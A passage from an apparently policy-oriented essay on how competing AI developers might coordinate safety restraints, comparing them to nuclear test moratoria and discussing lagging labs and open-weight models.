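A and B should watch how close C is and mostly disregard how it behaves. France's tests in 1960 strained the first moratorium, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 survived greater strain. France and China refused to sign it and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The superpowers were so far ahead that they could ignore this. A and B could likewise each decide privately not to treat anything C does as the other's failure to respond, and to reconsider only if C comes within two months of them.

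Some Chinese laboratories may also agree to some steps. Zhipu AI, for example, was among the companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. But a developer that is behind has good reason to refuse a pause, because it would be agreeing to stay there. Reagan objected to Gorbachev's moratorium for much the same reason. C could adopt filters and published tests and still hope to catch up, because neither holds developers to their current positions.

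An open-weight model already on the internet can't reciprocate. Once such a model has an ability that A reserves for vetted customers, A gains little by keeping that ability restricted and can restrict newer abilities instead. A should be careful with this reasoning, which is the same as OpenAI's argument that a safeguard matters less once a rival has released something worse. A should apply it only to steps above the floor, and only after testing what the open model can do.
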